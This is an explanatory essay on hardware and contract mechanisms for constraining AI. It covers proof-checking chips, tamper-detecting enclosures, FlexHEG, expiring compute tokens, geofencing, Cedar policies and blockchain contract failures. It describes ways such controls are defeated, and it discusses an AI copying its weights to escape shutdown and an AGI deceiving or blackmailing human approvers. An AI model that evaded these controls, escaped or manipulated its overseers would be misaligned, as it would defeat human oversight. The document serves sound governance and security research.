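Long proofs cause a similar difficulty. Claude's proof about one program of 18,000 instructions was about 600,000 lines long, and a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would waste a lot of time if every GPU checked it. One computer could check the proof and sign a certificate for the others. But the GPUs would run anything signed with that computer's key, so an attacker who stole the key could make them run code that has no proof.

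The chip also has to deal with programs that run other programs. Suppose someone proves that a Python interpreter never crashes or writes outside its own memory. The chip would accept the interpreter, which could then run any Python script, including a harmful one, because the chip treats the script as data. Neural networks raise the same problem, since a short, proven program can run a network with any weights. The specification would therefore have to restrict the data too, for example by requiring the interpreter to check a proof for each script.

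### Signed code and proven code

Many commercial chips already perform the first two steps, which engineers call secure boot. Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a device with secure boot runs firmware (the low-level software that operates it) only if its manufacturer has signed it. Some devices also store a version number, so that nobody can reinstall an old version with known flaws.

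A signature doesn't show that code is safe. A chip that checks only signatures will run a program with a security hole if the manufacturer signed it, and malicious code if a thief signed it with a stolen key. A proof check would reject either program if it violated the specification.

New security rules for AI still rely on signatures. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires that the chips holding a protected model run only authorised, signed code. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes chips that stop working when a signed licence runs out, and points out that whoever holds the signing key has the real authority.

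Apple has a more open arrangement for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from its devices. According to *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, Apple publishes every version of the servers' software for inspection. Each server attests to the version it is running, and the user's device decides whether to accept it. Apple could also publish a proof with each version. Users could check the proof on their own computers, and attestation would confirm that the server had run the proven version, even without a proof checker in the server's chip.

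Companies are extending this kind of protection to larger systems. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts all connections between its 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. A talk titled *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes combining today's patchwork of attestation features to cover a whole data centre, with security cameras that outsiders can check. But Petrie and Aarne note that attestation can only show how someone has used a chip. It doesn't stop the owner from running other software without safeguards, and Tegmark and Omohundro want the hardware to prevent that.

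### Proving that a processor follows its instructions

A proof about a program guarantees little if the processor executes the program wrongly. Programmers rely on the instruction set, which defines what each instruction does to the registers and memory. Engineers describe the chip in a language such as Verilog, as registers, wires and logic gates whose values change at every clock tick. To verify a processor, they prove that the circuit always produces the results the instruction set requires.

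Proving that a processor executes instructions correctly is hard partly because most processors start one instruction before finishing the previous one. Suppose one instruction puts 5 in register r1 and the next adds 1 to r1. The result should be 6, but if the second instruction reads r1 too early, it adds 1 to the old value. The proof has to rule out such mistakes for every sequence of instructions.

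Researchers have proved properties of small designs. *A Verified Information-Flow Architecture* (2015) studies SAFE, a computer that attaches a tag such as "secret" to each piece of data and checks the tags as it runs. The proof shows that secrets cannot influence public results, but it covers a simplified model that does only one thing at a time. At the programming conference SPLASH in 2021, Andres Erbsen, Samuel Gruetter and colleagues presented a single proof about the application, compiler and processor of a lamp that people switch on over a network.

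*Rigorous Hardware Software Codesign for Secure Compartmentalization on Embedded Devices* (Vijayaraghavan, 2025) describes a newer, unfinished project to verify a processor for CHERIoT, a design with built-in memory protection. Each memory address a program holds comes with limits on what the program may do there. The processor works on at least three instructions at once, and the plan is to build verified software on top of it.

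### Devices that leak nothing beyond their specification

A processor that computes every result correctly can still leak secrets through the time it takes. For example, a device might check a four-digit PIN one digit at a time and stop at the first wrong digit. A guess with the right first digit then takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker who measures the delay can find the digits one by one in at most 40 guesses, instead of up to 10,000.

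Anish Athalye and his colleagues built the tools Knox and its successor, Parfait, to prove that a device has no leaks of this kind. *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (2024), by Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, applies Parfait to hardware security modules, small devices that store a secret key and do one job with it.

Their definition of "leaks nothing" uses an imaginary second device, the emulator, which has no access to the secret. It can obtain only the answers that the specification allows, such as "PIN correct" or "PIN wrong". If it can imitate every signal on the real device's wires at every clock tick, those signals reveal nothing beyond the permitted answers. The faulty PIN checker fails this test because its delay depends on how many digits were right, which the emulator can't determine from those answers.

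Knox compared the circuit directly with the specification. This worked for simple devices, but its automatic solver could not handle the comparison when the software used public-key cryptography. Parfait splits the comparison into four smaller ones by adding three levels between the specification and the circuit: a program in a language designed for proofs, the same program in C, and the assembly code. If each level leaks no more than the one above it, the circuit leaks no more than the specification.

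Athalye and colleagues verified an application that signs certificates and another that protects stored passwords, each on two small processors called Ibex and PicoRV32.

| Device | Lines of specification | Lines of software | Lines of hardware design | Computer time to check the hardware proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certificate signer, Ibex | 40 | 2,300 | 13,500 | 80 hours |
| Certificate signer, PicoRV32 | 40 | 2,300 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
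| Password device, Ibex | 30 | 1,000 | 13,500 | 6 minutes |
| Password device, PicoRV32 | 30 | 1,000 | 3,000 | About 8 minutes |

The verification required surprisingly little handwritten proof: 500 lines for the certificate software, 200 for the password software and about 300 for the Ibex hardware. Once the tools existed, a developer wrote and verified the password software in two hours. Switching to the second processor took another two hours and 10 lines of proof. These figures exclude the large earlier proofs that the project reused, including CompCert and a verified cryptography library.

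The certificate signer produced only 1.1 signatures a second on Ibex, compared with 12.5 and 13.7 for two commercial devices with different processors. The CompCert compiler caused much of the gap, since the same software produced 8.1 signatures a second when compiled with GCC.

Parfait is strong evidence that engineers can prove that the simplest parts of a proof-checking chip are secure, such as the part that stores its signing key. It is weaker evidence for GPUs, which are far more complex. The Ibex processor handles two instructions at a time, while Nvidia's H100 GPU has 80 billion transistors. Athalye and colleagues think they would need new techniques even for the fast processors in ordinary computers, which execute instructions out of order.

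### Tamper sensors and erased keys

Parfait's proofs cover an attacker who can send any digital signal to the device and read every signal that comes back, but not one who opens the device or measures its heat, radio emissions or power use. Engineers can protect a chip from these attacks by sealing it in an enclosure that detects tampering.

Petrie and Aarne describe several designs. In one, a fine wire runs back and forth through the enclosure's walls, and a circuit constantly measures the wire's electrical resistance. Drilling through a wall damages the wire and changes the resistance, and the device then erases its secret keys (zeroisation). Without the keys, it can't decrypt its stored data or sign a report. A battery keeps the sensors working if someone unplugs the device. Another design derives the key from the enclosure's electrical properties, so damaging the enclosure destroys the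 key.

Zeroisation protects secrets, but the attacker may be the chip's owner, who may only want to run it without its rules. In that case, the chip must also stop working. It could contain thousands or millions of tiny one-way switches that the alarm would flip to disable it permanently. Speakers at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, reported tests of a GPU that destroys itself when it detects tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the idea to laboratories, where an intrusion could trigger the destruction of dangerous chemicals or biological materials.

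Some attacks leave the walls intact, so Tegmark and Omohundro suggest also measuring temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. They want readings from several sensors to be cross-checked, because an attacker might fool a single sensor, for example by altering a camera's video stream.

Suppose each of three sensors independently misses 1% of attacks. If any one of them can raise the alarm, only one attack in a million gets past all three. If two must agree, about three attacks in 10,000 get through, but false alarms are rarer. False alarms matter when they destroy expensive equipment. If each of 100,000 GPUs had one false alarm per century, their owner would lose about 1,000 GPUs a year. The misses are also unlikely to be independent, because a clever attacker will look for a method that none of the sensors can detect.

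Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an attacker might also set off the alarm to destroy the equipment. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the alarm system separate from the processor that enforces the rules, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

Tegmark and Omohundro ultimately want to prove that the sensors detect every physically possible attack. A proof could show that any hole wider than the gap between two wires must damage one of them, wherever someone drills. That would cover infinitely many attacks, but not a thinner drill or an X-ray machine. Such a proof covers only the attacks in the engineers' model, and nobody has a complete list of the physically possible ones.

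Today's best enclosures protect devices much smaller than AI servers. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, some of which IBM makes, though an older IBM device had been broken. They thought a national intelligence agency could probably defeat even the best enclosures. A GPU is also harder to seal because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or coolant may have to pass through the enclosure.

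*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues for a lower standard, under which inspectors can reliably detect tampering with a chip after it happens. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material in a similar way. Detection may be enough to deter a government that expects regular inspections, but it would not stop a terrorist group, or an AI that needs to break the rules only once.

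### Assumptions that failed in real chips

Proofs about chips have so far covered simplified models, and attackers have often found what the models left out.

The first omission was time, because an instruction set defines what an instruction computes but usually not how long it takes. On one common ARM processor, multiplying some numbers takes longer than multiplying others, so software designed to avoid timing leaks could still leak secrets there. In 2018 researchers revealed the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which affected most fast processors. These processors start work before it is certain to be needed. They discard unneeded results, but the discarded work can affect the timing of later operations and so reveal secrets. *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts* (Lau, 2026) develops ways to prove that hardware meets a stricter contract that includes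 timing.

Proofs about software also assume that memory keeps its contents until a program changes them. In 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel showed that repeatedly accessing one part of a memory chip could change data stored nearby. They produced such errors, now known as Rowhammer, in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A program could therefore pass its proof check and then change in memory before or while it ran, leaving the processor running code that the proof doesn't cover.

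A correct design can also fail if it is configured wrongly. A modern chip combines many components, and software has to configure the barriers between them. According to *Sockeye* (2025), the manuals run to thousands of pages of informal text, and engineers often make mistakes. Sockeye is a language for formally describing a whole chip's protections, so a computer can prove a security property or find a case where the property fails.

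Hidden circuits violate the assumption that the factory built the chip as designed. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack in which a manufacturer adds a tiny capacitor to a chip. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. A proof about the original design wouldn't rule out this attack because the capacitor isn't in the design. In 2013, other researchers showed that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip without adding any parts, by changing the chemical treatment of existing transistors. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) examines how easily someone could hide changes in the standard building blocks of chips.

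Tegmark and Omohundro propose protecting factories with proven systems and designing chips so that inspectors can find dangerous flaws. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design of the security processor and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. If 1% of a batch contained a hidden circuit, scanning 300 chips would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. This works only if the circuit shows up in the scan, and a single altered chip would probably escape detection. Petrie and Aarne also suggest buying three security processors from different manufacturers and following the majority when they disagree.

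*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues from the same month, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance that a chip is free of hidden changes if the adversary is highly capable. A software update cannot repair such changes.

The most direct challenge to attestation came in 2025, when researchers published three physical attacks on secure enclaves, the protected areas in which products from Intel, AMD and Nvidia run sensitive code. Enclaves encrypt their data in memory, but their designers had assumed that nobody would have physical access to the connection between the processor and the memory. One group extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines, which let them run GPU programs outside the enclave and still pass Nvidia's check.

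Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that two blockchain services, Secret Network and Crust, had relied on attestation to prevent the people who ran their computers from tampering with other people's data. After the attacks, anyone could present a false attestation report. Remote users also could not tell whether a server was in a professional data centre or an attacker's home.

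Tegmark and Omohundro had cited Intel's SGX enclave as an example of the secure hardware that companies were already building. The manufacturers had not promised protection against such attacks, but a chip meant to restrain its own owner needs that protection. An owner who stole the attestation key could run any program on another machine and report that a proven one had run. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, addresses the threat of stolen keys by identifying each GPU from its physical characteristics. In small tests, the method recognised GPUs it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy.

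### The FlexHEG proposals

The most detailed plans for AI chips that enforce rules are in a set of April 2025 reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). ARIA commissioned the reports, and David Dalrymple, who co-wrote the first one, came up with the original concept.

Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". In the strongest version, all data and instructions entering or leaving pass through this processor. The AI chip could then remain huge and secret, while outsiders could inspect the published design of the much smaller processor that controls it.

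This makes FlexHEG a plausible place for a proof checker, since its guarantee processor can run general-purpose programs. Proving that processor's design correct would be closer to what Parfait has achieved than proving a whole GPU correct. However, Petrie and colleagues mostly discuss simpler rules, such as limits on the computing power used to train a model or on where a chip may operate. The AI chip would still have to execute an approved program correctly.

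The guarantee processor would also encrypt data before it left the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take computation equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity. They suggest using special circuits for this.

To keep the rules up to date, the guarantee processor might block the chip unless its owner installed a software update every three months. Updates could require approval from the owner alone or from a group of countries. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect the technology's most distinctive advantages to be in international agreements. A country could show that it was complying without revealing its AI research.

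Progress since then has been modest. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls FlexHEGs conceptual. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, the projects received about $4 million in November 2024 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. A team demonstrated an early prototype that month, but the article reports finding no active FlexHEG projects and says progress seemed to have stalled. The existing prototype measures a chip's power use in detail, which can indicate what kind of work the chip is doing.

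In April 2026 Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. He judged that a counter built into the chip to measure its computations was technically plausible but had no working prototype. One proposal would check that the owner has a licence using 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100, so chip space isn't the main obstacle. Developing the technology and deploying it widely enough would take an estimated five and a half to eight years.

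Some current work tries to avoid new chips. The start-up TamperSec says it is developing secure enclosures for AI hardware, according to a recruitment post by jonathan h. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting devices on the cables leading out of a data centre to record fingerprints of all the traffic. Inspectors could later ask the operator to show what computation had produced a given piece of traffic. Both sides could watch the device through passive optical splitters, so neither would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

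*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar approach for existing hardware, with guards and inspections as well as seals and signing keys. These systems are easier to build than a chip with a proof checker, but they detect forbidden programs rather than prevent them from running. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls for a publicly funded research programme to develop stronger hardware.

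### The chips outside the rule

Tegmark and Omohundro's comparison with drug approval works well for a developer's duty to show that a product is safe, but less well for enforcement. A pharmacy that sells an unapproved drug mainly endangers its own customers, while one data centre that ignores the rules could endanger people anywhere. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) argues that safety rules are effective only if governments can be sure that no serious attempt to evade them would succeed.

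Tegmark and Omohundro want governments to require all makers of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that it runs only proven code. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so this rule is more realistic than it would be for ordinary electronics. But Ansari warns that production may become less concentrated before the technology is ready. Petrie and colleagues note that a country able to make its own chips could leave an agreement by producing chips without the safeguards.

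Someone also has to define "sufficiently powerful". If a rule exempts any chip with less than half the power of the best GPU, a developer can get the same computing power by buying more than twice as many exempt chips. Connecting them takes time and electricity, which makes evasion more expensive but still possible. A lower threshold would close this gap but would bring gaming computers and perhaps phones under the rule.

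Even a perfect rule for new chips would leave old ones in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also predicts that a significant share of the world's computing power will remain outside any such system during a long transition.

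The old chips' share of the world's AI computing power would shrink faster than the danger they pose. If total computing power doubled every year and all new chips complied, the old chips would provide only about 6% of it after four years, even if none of them broke. But they would still be as powerful as when the rule began, so their owners could run every model they could run then, and probably better ones as software improved.

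Owners could add enclosures to some existing servers, and the authorities could register or buy others, but people who intend to break the rules will not volunteer. Petrie and colleagues accept that motivated groups will always find some unprotected chips, and they expect hardware rules to govern only the AI development that needs the most computing power. Preventing new frontier models from leaving protected chips in usable form would be a partial remedy, but it would not affect models that anyone can already download. A terrorist group running one of those models on old GPUs would not face Tegmark and Omohundro's checkpoint at the data centre, so stopping it would depend on later checkpoints, such as the one at the DNA synthesiser.

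## Provable contracts that govern what devices may do

Even if someone runs a dangerous AI on a noncompliant chip, other machines can still reject its commands. Tegmark and Omohundro want to protect every sensitive device with provable contracts, which check each requested action against a formal rule before the device acts. The check uses only the request and the attached evidence, so the AI that sent them can be a neural network that nobody understands.

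### From a request to an action

Suppose a hospital pump gives a strong painkiller on the advice of an AI, and its rule is that a patient may receive at most 10 milligrams in any four hours. A request would go through five steps:

1. The AI asks for a dose of 4 milligrams and attaches evidence, such as a prescription that a doctor has digitally signed.
2. The pump's controller looks up the time and the doses it has already given.
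3. The controller checks the evidence and checks that the new dose would comply with the rule.
4. If both checks succeed, the controller powers the motor for long enough to deliver 4 milligrams. Otherwise, the motor stays off.
5. The controller records the dose.

The record is needed because several harmless actions can add up to a harmful one. Three doses of 4 milligrams within an hour would each be under the limit, but together they would total 12 milligrams, so the controller has to refuse the third. The AI must also have no other way to start the motor.

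The controller can check a single dose by addition. A proof becomes useful when the AI needs approval for a program that adjusts the dose every minute to the patient's breathing and heart rate. The AI can supply a proof that the program stays within the limit whatever the readings are, and the controller only has to check that proof.

| Evidence | What it could show | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
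| Digital signature | A doctor approved the prescription | The doctor made a mistake, or someone stole the signing key |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The patient's record lists no allergy to the drug, although the pump never sees the record | The record is incomplete |
| Code proof | The dosing program never exceeds the limit | The limit is too high for this patient |

Keeping the motor off is a sensible default for a device that is harmless when idle, such as a DNA synthesiser. But a ventilator that switched itself off after a failed check could kill the patient. A ventilator's contract would also have to state what it does when no valid request arrives, such as continuing at the last approved setting.

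### From vending machines to AGI

The computer scientist Nick Szabo proposed smart contracts in 1993. He considered the vending machine their primitive ancestor, because it enforces a simple deal and breaking into it costs more than the coins inside are worth. He also imagined a car that would return control of its keys to the bank if the owner stopped repaying the loan, though he noted that this shouldn't happen while the car is travelling at motorway speed.

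Szabo's idea became practical with blockchains, which are records of transactions that many computers maintain together. On the Ethereum blockchain, people can publish smart contracts that hold money and pay it out automatically. In October 2014, before Ethereum had launched, *Cryptocurrencies, Smart Contracts, and Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2014) connected such contracts to AI in two ways. Contracts about the physical world would need AI to interpret it, for example to decide whether the weather had been bad enough for a farmer's insurance to pay out. Contracts could also impose legal and safety rules on AI systems, such as traffic law on self-driving cars.

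The 2014 essay did not explain how a contract could rely on an AI that might be lying. Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is to use proofs, which a device can check without trusting whoever wrote them. Proofs don't help with the farmer's insurance, where the difficulty is finding out what the weather was.

Omohundro's *Regulating AGI*, published in November 2025, argues that provable contracts will have to do much of what liability law does now. Liability law lets people sue a company whose product harms them, which gives the company a reason to make the product safe. Omohundro thinks this can work for today's AI but expects it to fail against AGI. Victims can sue only if they know who caused the harm, and an AGI that can break into computers could erase the records or frame someone else. People can also modify an open model on an ordinary graphics card and run it anonymously.

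Omohundro also rejects the common proposal to keep "humans in the loop", in which a person approves important actions. People think too slowly to supervise an AGI, and it could deceive, bribe or blackmail whoever gives the approval. He wants humans to "define the loop" instead, by writing rules in advance that secure hardware or a blockchain would apply to every action.

Omohundro's case against relying on liability alone is strong, because damages are no use when nobody can find the culprit or nobody is left to sue. But a provable contract cannot stop a harmful action that its rule allows, and a court can still hold a company responsible for a harm that no one foresaw. Liability and provable contracts would work better together, and Omohundro wants to integrate the contracts with the legal system.

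He also offers a solution for proofs that are far too long for a small device to check. A powerful computer can use some of the methods called zero-knowledge proofs to compress a long proof into a short certificate, and the device checks only the certificate.

### How contracts on blockchains have failed

Blockchains are the largest trial of automatic contracts so far, and anyone who finds a flaw can steal real money. On 3 November 2025 an attacker took $128.64 million from the exchange Balancer in under 30 minutes, according to Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*. The security company Certora had proved two properties of the affected type of contract in 2022. Both proofs were about the shares that Balancer issues to people who deposit money:

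- The shares that users hold never add up to more than the total the contract has issued.
- Nobody can create new shares without adding assets.

Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains that neither property ruled out a small rounding error in the price of a trade. Suppose a customer wants 9 units of a currency that the contract values at 1.1 each. The true value is 9.9, but the contract rounds it down to 9 and undercharges the customer by about 9%. On a trade of 9 million units, rounding would cost the exchange almost nothing, and the developers wrote in a code comment that the effect should be minimal. The attacker drained the pool until the amounts were tiny, then made dozens of small trades.

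Certora names two further properties that would have exposed the flaw, one of which is that swapping one currency for another and back never leaves the customer with more than before. Certora's 2022 proofs had also replaced some of the contract's arithmetic with a simpler version, which can hide rounding errors. The newer version of Balancer was too complicated for Certora's tool to verify completely, so Certora proved the swapping property for a simplified model and added tests.

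Repeated inspection does not guarantee safety either. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) reports that the company reviewed Balancer three times in 2021 and found other rounding problems. Hacken's *Q1 2026 Security Report* (2026) lists six audited projects that lost a total of $37.7 million to contract flaws in three months. One of them had been audited 18 times.

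The larger losses come from failures outside the contracts. In April 2026 an attacker stole $292 million from KelpDAO, whose contract on Ethereum released money when it received a signed message from another blockchain. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) reports that the contract worked as designed. But KelpDAO had set it to accept messages signed by only one outside verifier, and the attacker had taken over that verifier. OpenZeppelin's *Lessons from KelpDAO Hack* points out that an audit of one contract doesn't cover the outside systems that the contract depends on.

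This pattern is common. According to Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security Report* (2026), thieves took about $764 million in 67 incidents that quarter. Contract bugs caused 44 of the incidents but only about 11% of the losses. Operational and infrastructure failures caused 21 incidents and 88% of the losses.

Likewise, a thief who steals the doctor's key would not need to find a flaw in the hospital pump. Runtime Verification recommends listing everyone a system trusts and working out what an attacker could do by taking over each one. The company sells this service, but the advice fits the KelpDAO case because such a list would have shown that one signer could release more than $1 billion. KelpDAO could then have required several signers or limited how much money could leave at once.

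Zero-knowledge proof systems have failed too. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* describes the first two known attacks on such systems in live use, both in 2026. The developers had not properly finished a one-time set-up procedure, which let people produce valid-looking proofs of false statements. Friendly hackers used one of the flaws to rescue about $1.5 million before thieves could take it. A device that accepts compressed proofs would rely on the zero-knowledge system as well as on its proof checker.

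### Policies for AI agents

The closest thing to a provable contract in everyday software is a policy engine, a program that decides whether to allow each request. Cedar is an open-source language for such policies, developed by Amazon. In December 2025 Amazon announced a service that checks each request from an AI agent to use a tool, such as a payment system, against Cedar policies before the tool receives it. A policy for a customer service agent might look like this:

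`permit(principal == Agent::"support", action == Action::"refund", resource) when { context.amount <= 500 };`

Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits, and a "forbid" policy overrides every "permit". Cedar's developers proved both properties in Lean for a model of Cedar, not for the faster Rust program that customers use. They compare that program with the model on millions of random inputs. In 2024 they reported that writing the proofs had exposed four bugs and that testing had found another 21.

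The agent doesn't have to prove anything, because the policies are simple enough for Cedar to evaluate directly. But Cedar evaluates each request separately, so under the policy above, an agent could pay 100 refunds of $500, totaling $50,000. To prevent this, the surrounding software has to keep a running total and include it with each request, as the hospital pump does with its record of doses. Cedar also can't stop an agent that finds the payment system's password and connects to the system directly.

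### Chips that run on tokens

Tegmark and Omohundro also describe a simpler kind of contract for AI chips, which does not require a proof about the program. They credit the idea to Anthony Aguirre, whose *Crypto-fed Computation* (2022) proposed chips that need a steady supply of cryptographic keys and slow down or stop without them. The supplier could see how much computing each customer was doing and stop it by withholding the keys. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to breeding dangerous bacteria that need a rare chemical, so that they die if they escape from the laboratory.

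Such a system can send each chip signed tokens that expire after a fixed time. Suppose a chip gets each new token halfway through the old one's lifetime. If the issuer stops sending tokens, the chip will keep running for at least half a token lifetime and at most a full one. The last column of the table assumes 100,000 chips.

| Token lifetime | Longest a chip can run after the issuer stops | Longest outage that stops no chips | Tokens issued per second |
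| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 333 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 56 |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours | 2.3 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 0.08 |

A short token lifetime is valuable if an AI is trying to escape. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, it could copy itself to another data centre in about 27 minutes. If tokens lasted 24 hours, it could do this dozens of times after the issuer tried to shut it down, but if they lasted 10 minutes, it could not finish one copy.

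But short lifetimes make the issuer's failures more damaging. If its computers broke down for three hours, chips with 10-minute tokens would stop for nearly all of that time. At $2 per chip per hour, the lost computing would be worth about $575,000, and the damage could be much worse if hospitals depended on that computing. With 24-hour tokens, every chip would keep running through the outage.

Several issuers can share the job of issuing tokens. Suppose there are five, each unavailable 1% of the time, and a chip needs tokens from any three. A single issuer would be unavailable for more than three and a half days a year. If the five failed independently, at least three would be down at the same time for about five minutes a year. Any three could still shut the chips down by refusing to issue tokens, and an attacker would have to steal three keys to keep the chips running.

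Aguirre worried that a chip might request extra keys and save them for later. Expiry dates prevent this if the chip's owner cannot set back its clock. He also described keys that each allow a fixed number of calculations. These need no clock, but they give less control over when a chip stops. A key for 3.6×10^18 calculations would last an hour on a chip running at 10^15 calculations a second, but ten hours if the chip ran at a tenth of that speed.

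Keys and tokens alone don't show the issuer what a chip is computing. Aguirre suggests that requests could include other information, as long as the chip can't fake it. A proof about the program would be one possibility.

### Expiry dates and location limits

Tegmark and Omohundro propose two related restrictions. "Mortal AI" would have a built-in expiry date, after which compliant chips would not run it. "Geofenced AI" would run only in permitted places, on chips that measure their position with GPS. But ordinary civilian GPS signals are easy to imitate, so an owner could broadcast false ones.

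A better method is to time a signal's round trip. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and nothing travels faster, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer without copying its signing key to a device closer to the server.

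*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges this method the best available for inspectors following up suspicious results. It considers the cost feasible but warns of significant shortcomings. It recommends that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

In early December 2026 the US Congress was still considering whether to require location checks. The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year after the bill becomes law to require a mechanism on exported chips that shows whether anyone has diverted them. The department could choose periodic audits instead of signal timing. Rehman objects that audits must be random or come at very short notice, because owners could otherwise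 move the evidence before inspectors arrive.

The main industry association has called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told a sponsor of the bill that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill may pass as part of the annual defence act. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed adding a group of measures on chip sales to China to that act, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports.

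Nvidia had announced three days earlier that it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying where chips are. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. It estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. It provides evidence for audits, whereas a geofenced chip would not run in the wrong place.

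### When a signature scheme fails

Signed prescriptions, tokens and location reports are useful only if nobody can forge their signatures. The security proof for a signature scheme usually shows that anyone who could forge signatures quickly could also solve a certain mathematical problem quickly. Many experts have failed to find a fast solution to that problem, so cryptographers assume that none exists.

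In July 2026 an AI model helped overturn such an assumption about HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for signatures that quantum computers can't forge. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but nobody had deployed it yet. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

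Cryptographers measure the strength of a key in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the number of bits cuts that work by far more than half. If 10,000 processors each try a billion steps a second, an attack that needs 2^128 steps takes about a billion billion years, while one that needs 2^64 steps takes three weeks.

A proof that a device acts only on valid signatures does not protect against forged signatures, because a forgery would count as valid. Designers can reduce the risk by requiring two signatures from schemes that depend on unrelated mathematical problems.

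One of Aguirre's designs instead relies on a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length number and is very hard to reverse. The manufacturer could store the hashes of 8,760 secret numbers in a chip, each number authorizing an hour of computing. The issuer would release one secret an hour, and the chip would hash it and look for a match. At 32 bytes each, a year's hashes would take up about 280 kilobytes. The security of hash functions also rests on an unproved assumption, but they have less of the mathematical structure that can lead to shortcuts.

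### Contracts about other contracts

People need to change a contract when its signature scheme fails or its rule turns out to be wrong, and a meta-contract can limit what the new rule may allow. Suppose a hospital's meta-contract forbids any rule for the painkiller that permits more than 15 milligrams in four hours. If a doctor raises the pump's limit from 10 to 12 milligrams, a short proof shows that every dose the new rule permits also satisfies the meta-contract. If the doctor accidentally types 120, no such proof exists, and the pump keeps its old rule. Cedar already supports such checks, because a solver can determine whether a new set of policies permits anything the old set did not.

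A meta-contract that sets a voting procedure might require six of nine officials to sign any change, and a week's delay before it takes effect. The delay would give people time to notice a malicious change, but it would also leave a known security flaw open for a week.

People also have to decide whether anyone may change the highest meta-contract. If nobody can, its mistakes are permanent, but if somebody can, whoever controls the procedure for changing it controls every contract below it. This is a particular problem for Tegmark and Omohundro's suggestion that the top level might encode basic human values, since people disagree about those values and revise them.

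### Whether contracts could end social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, each participant gains by acting selfishly, but all would be better off if they cooperated. Tegmark and Omohundro write that networks of provable contracts could "completely eliminate" such dilemmas by making participants bear the costs they impose on others.

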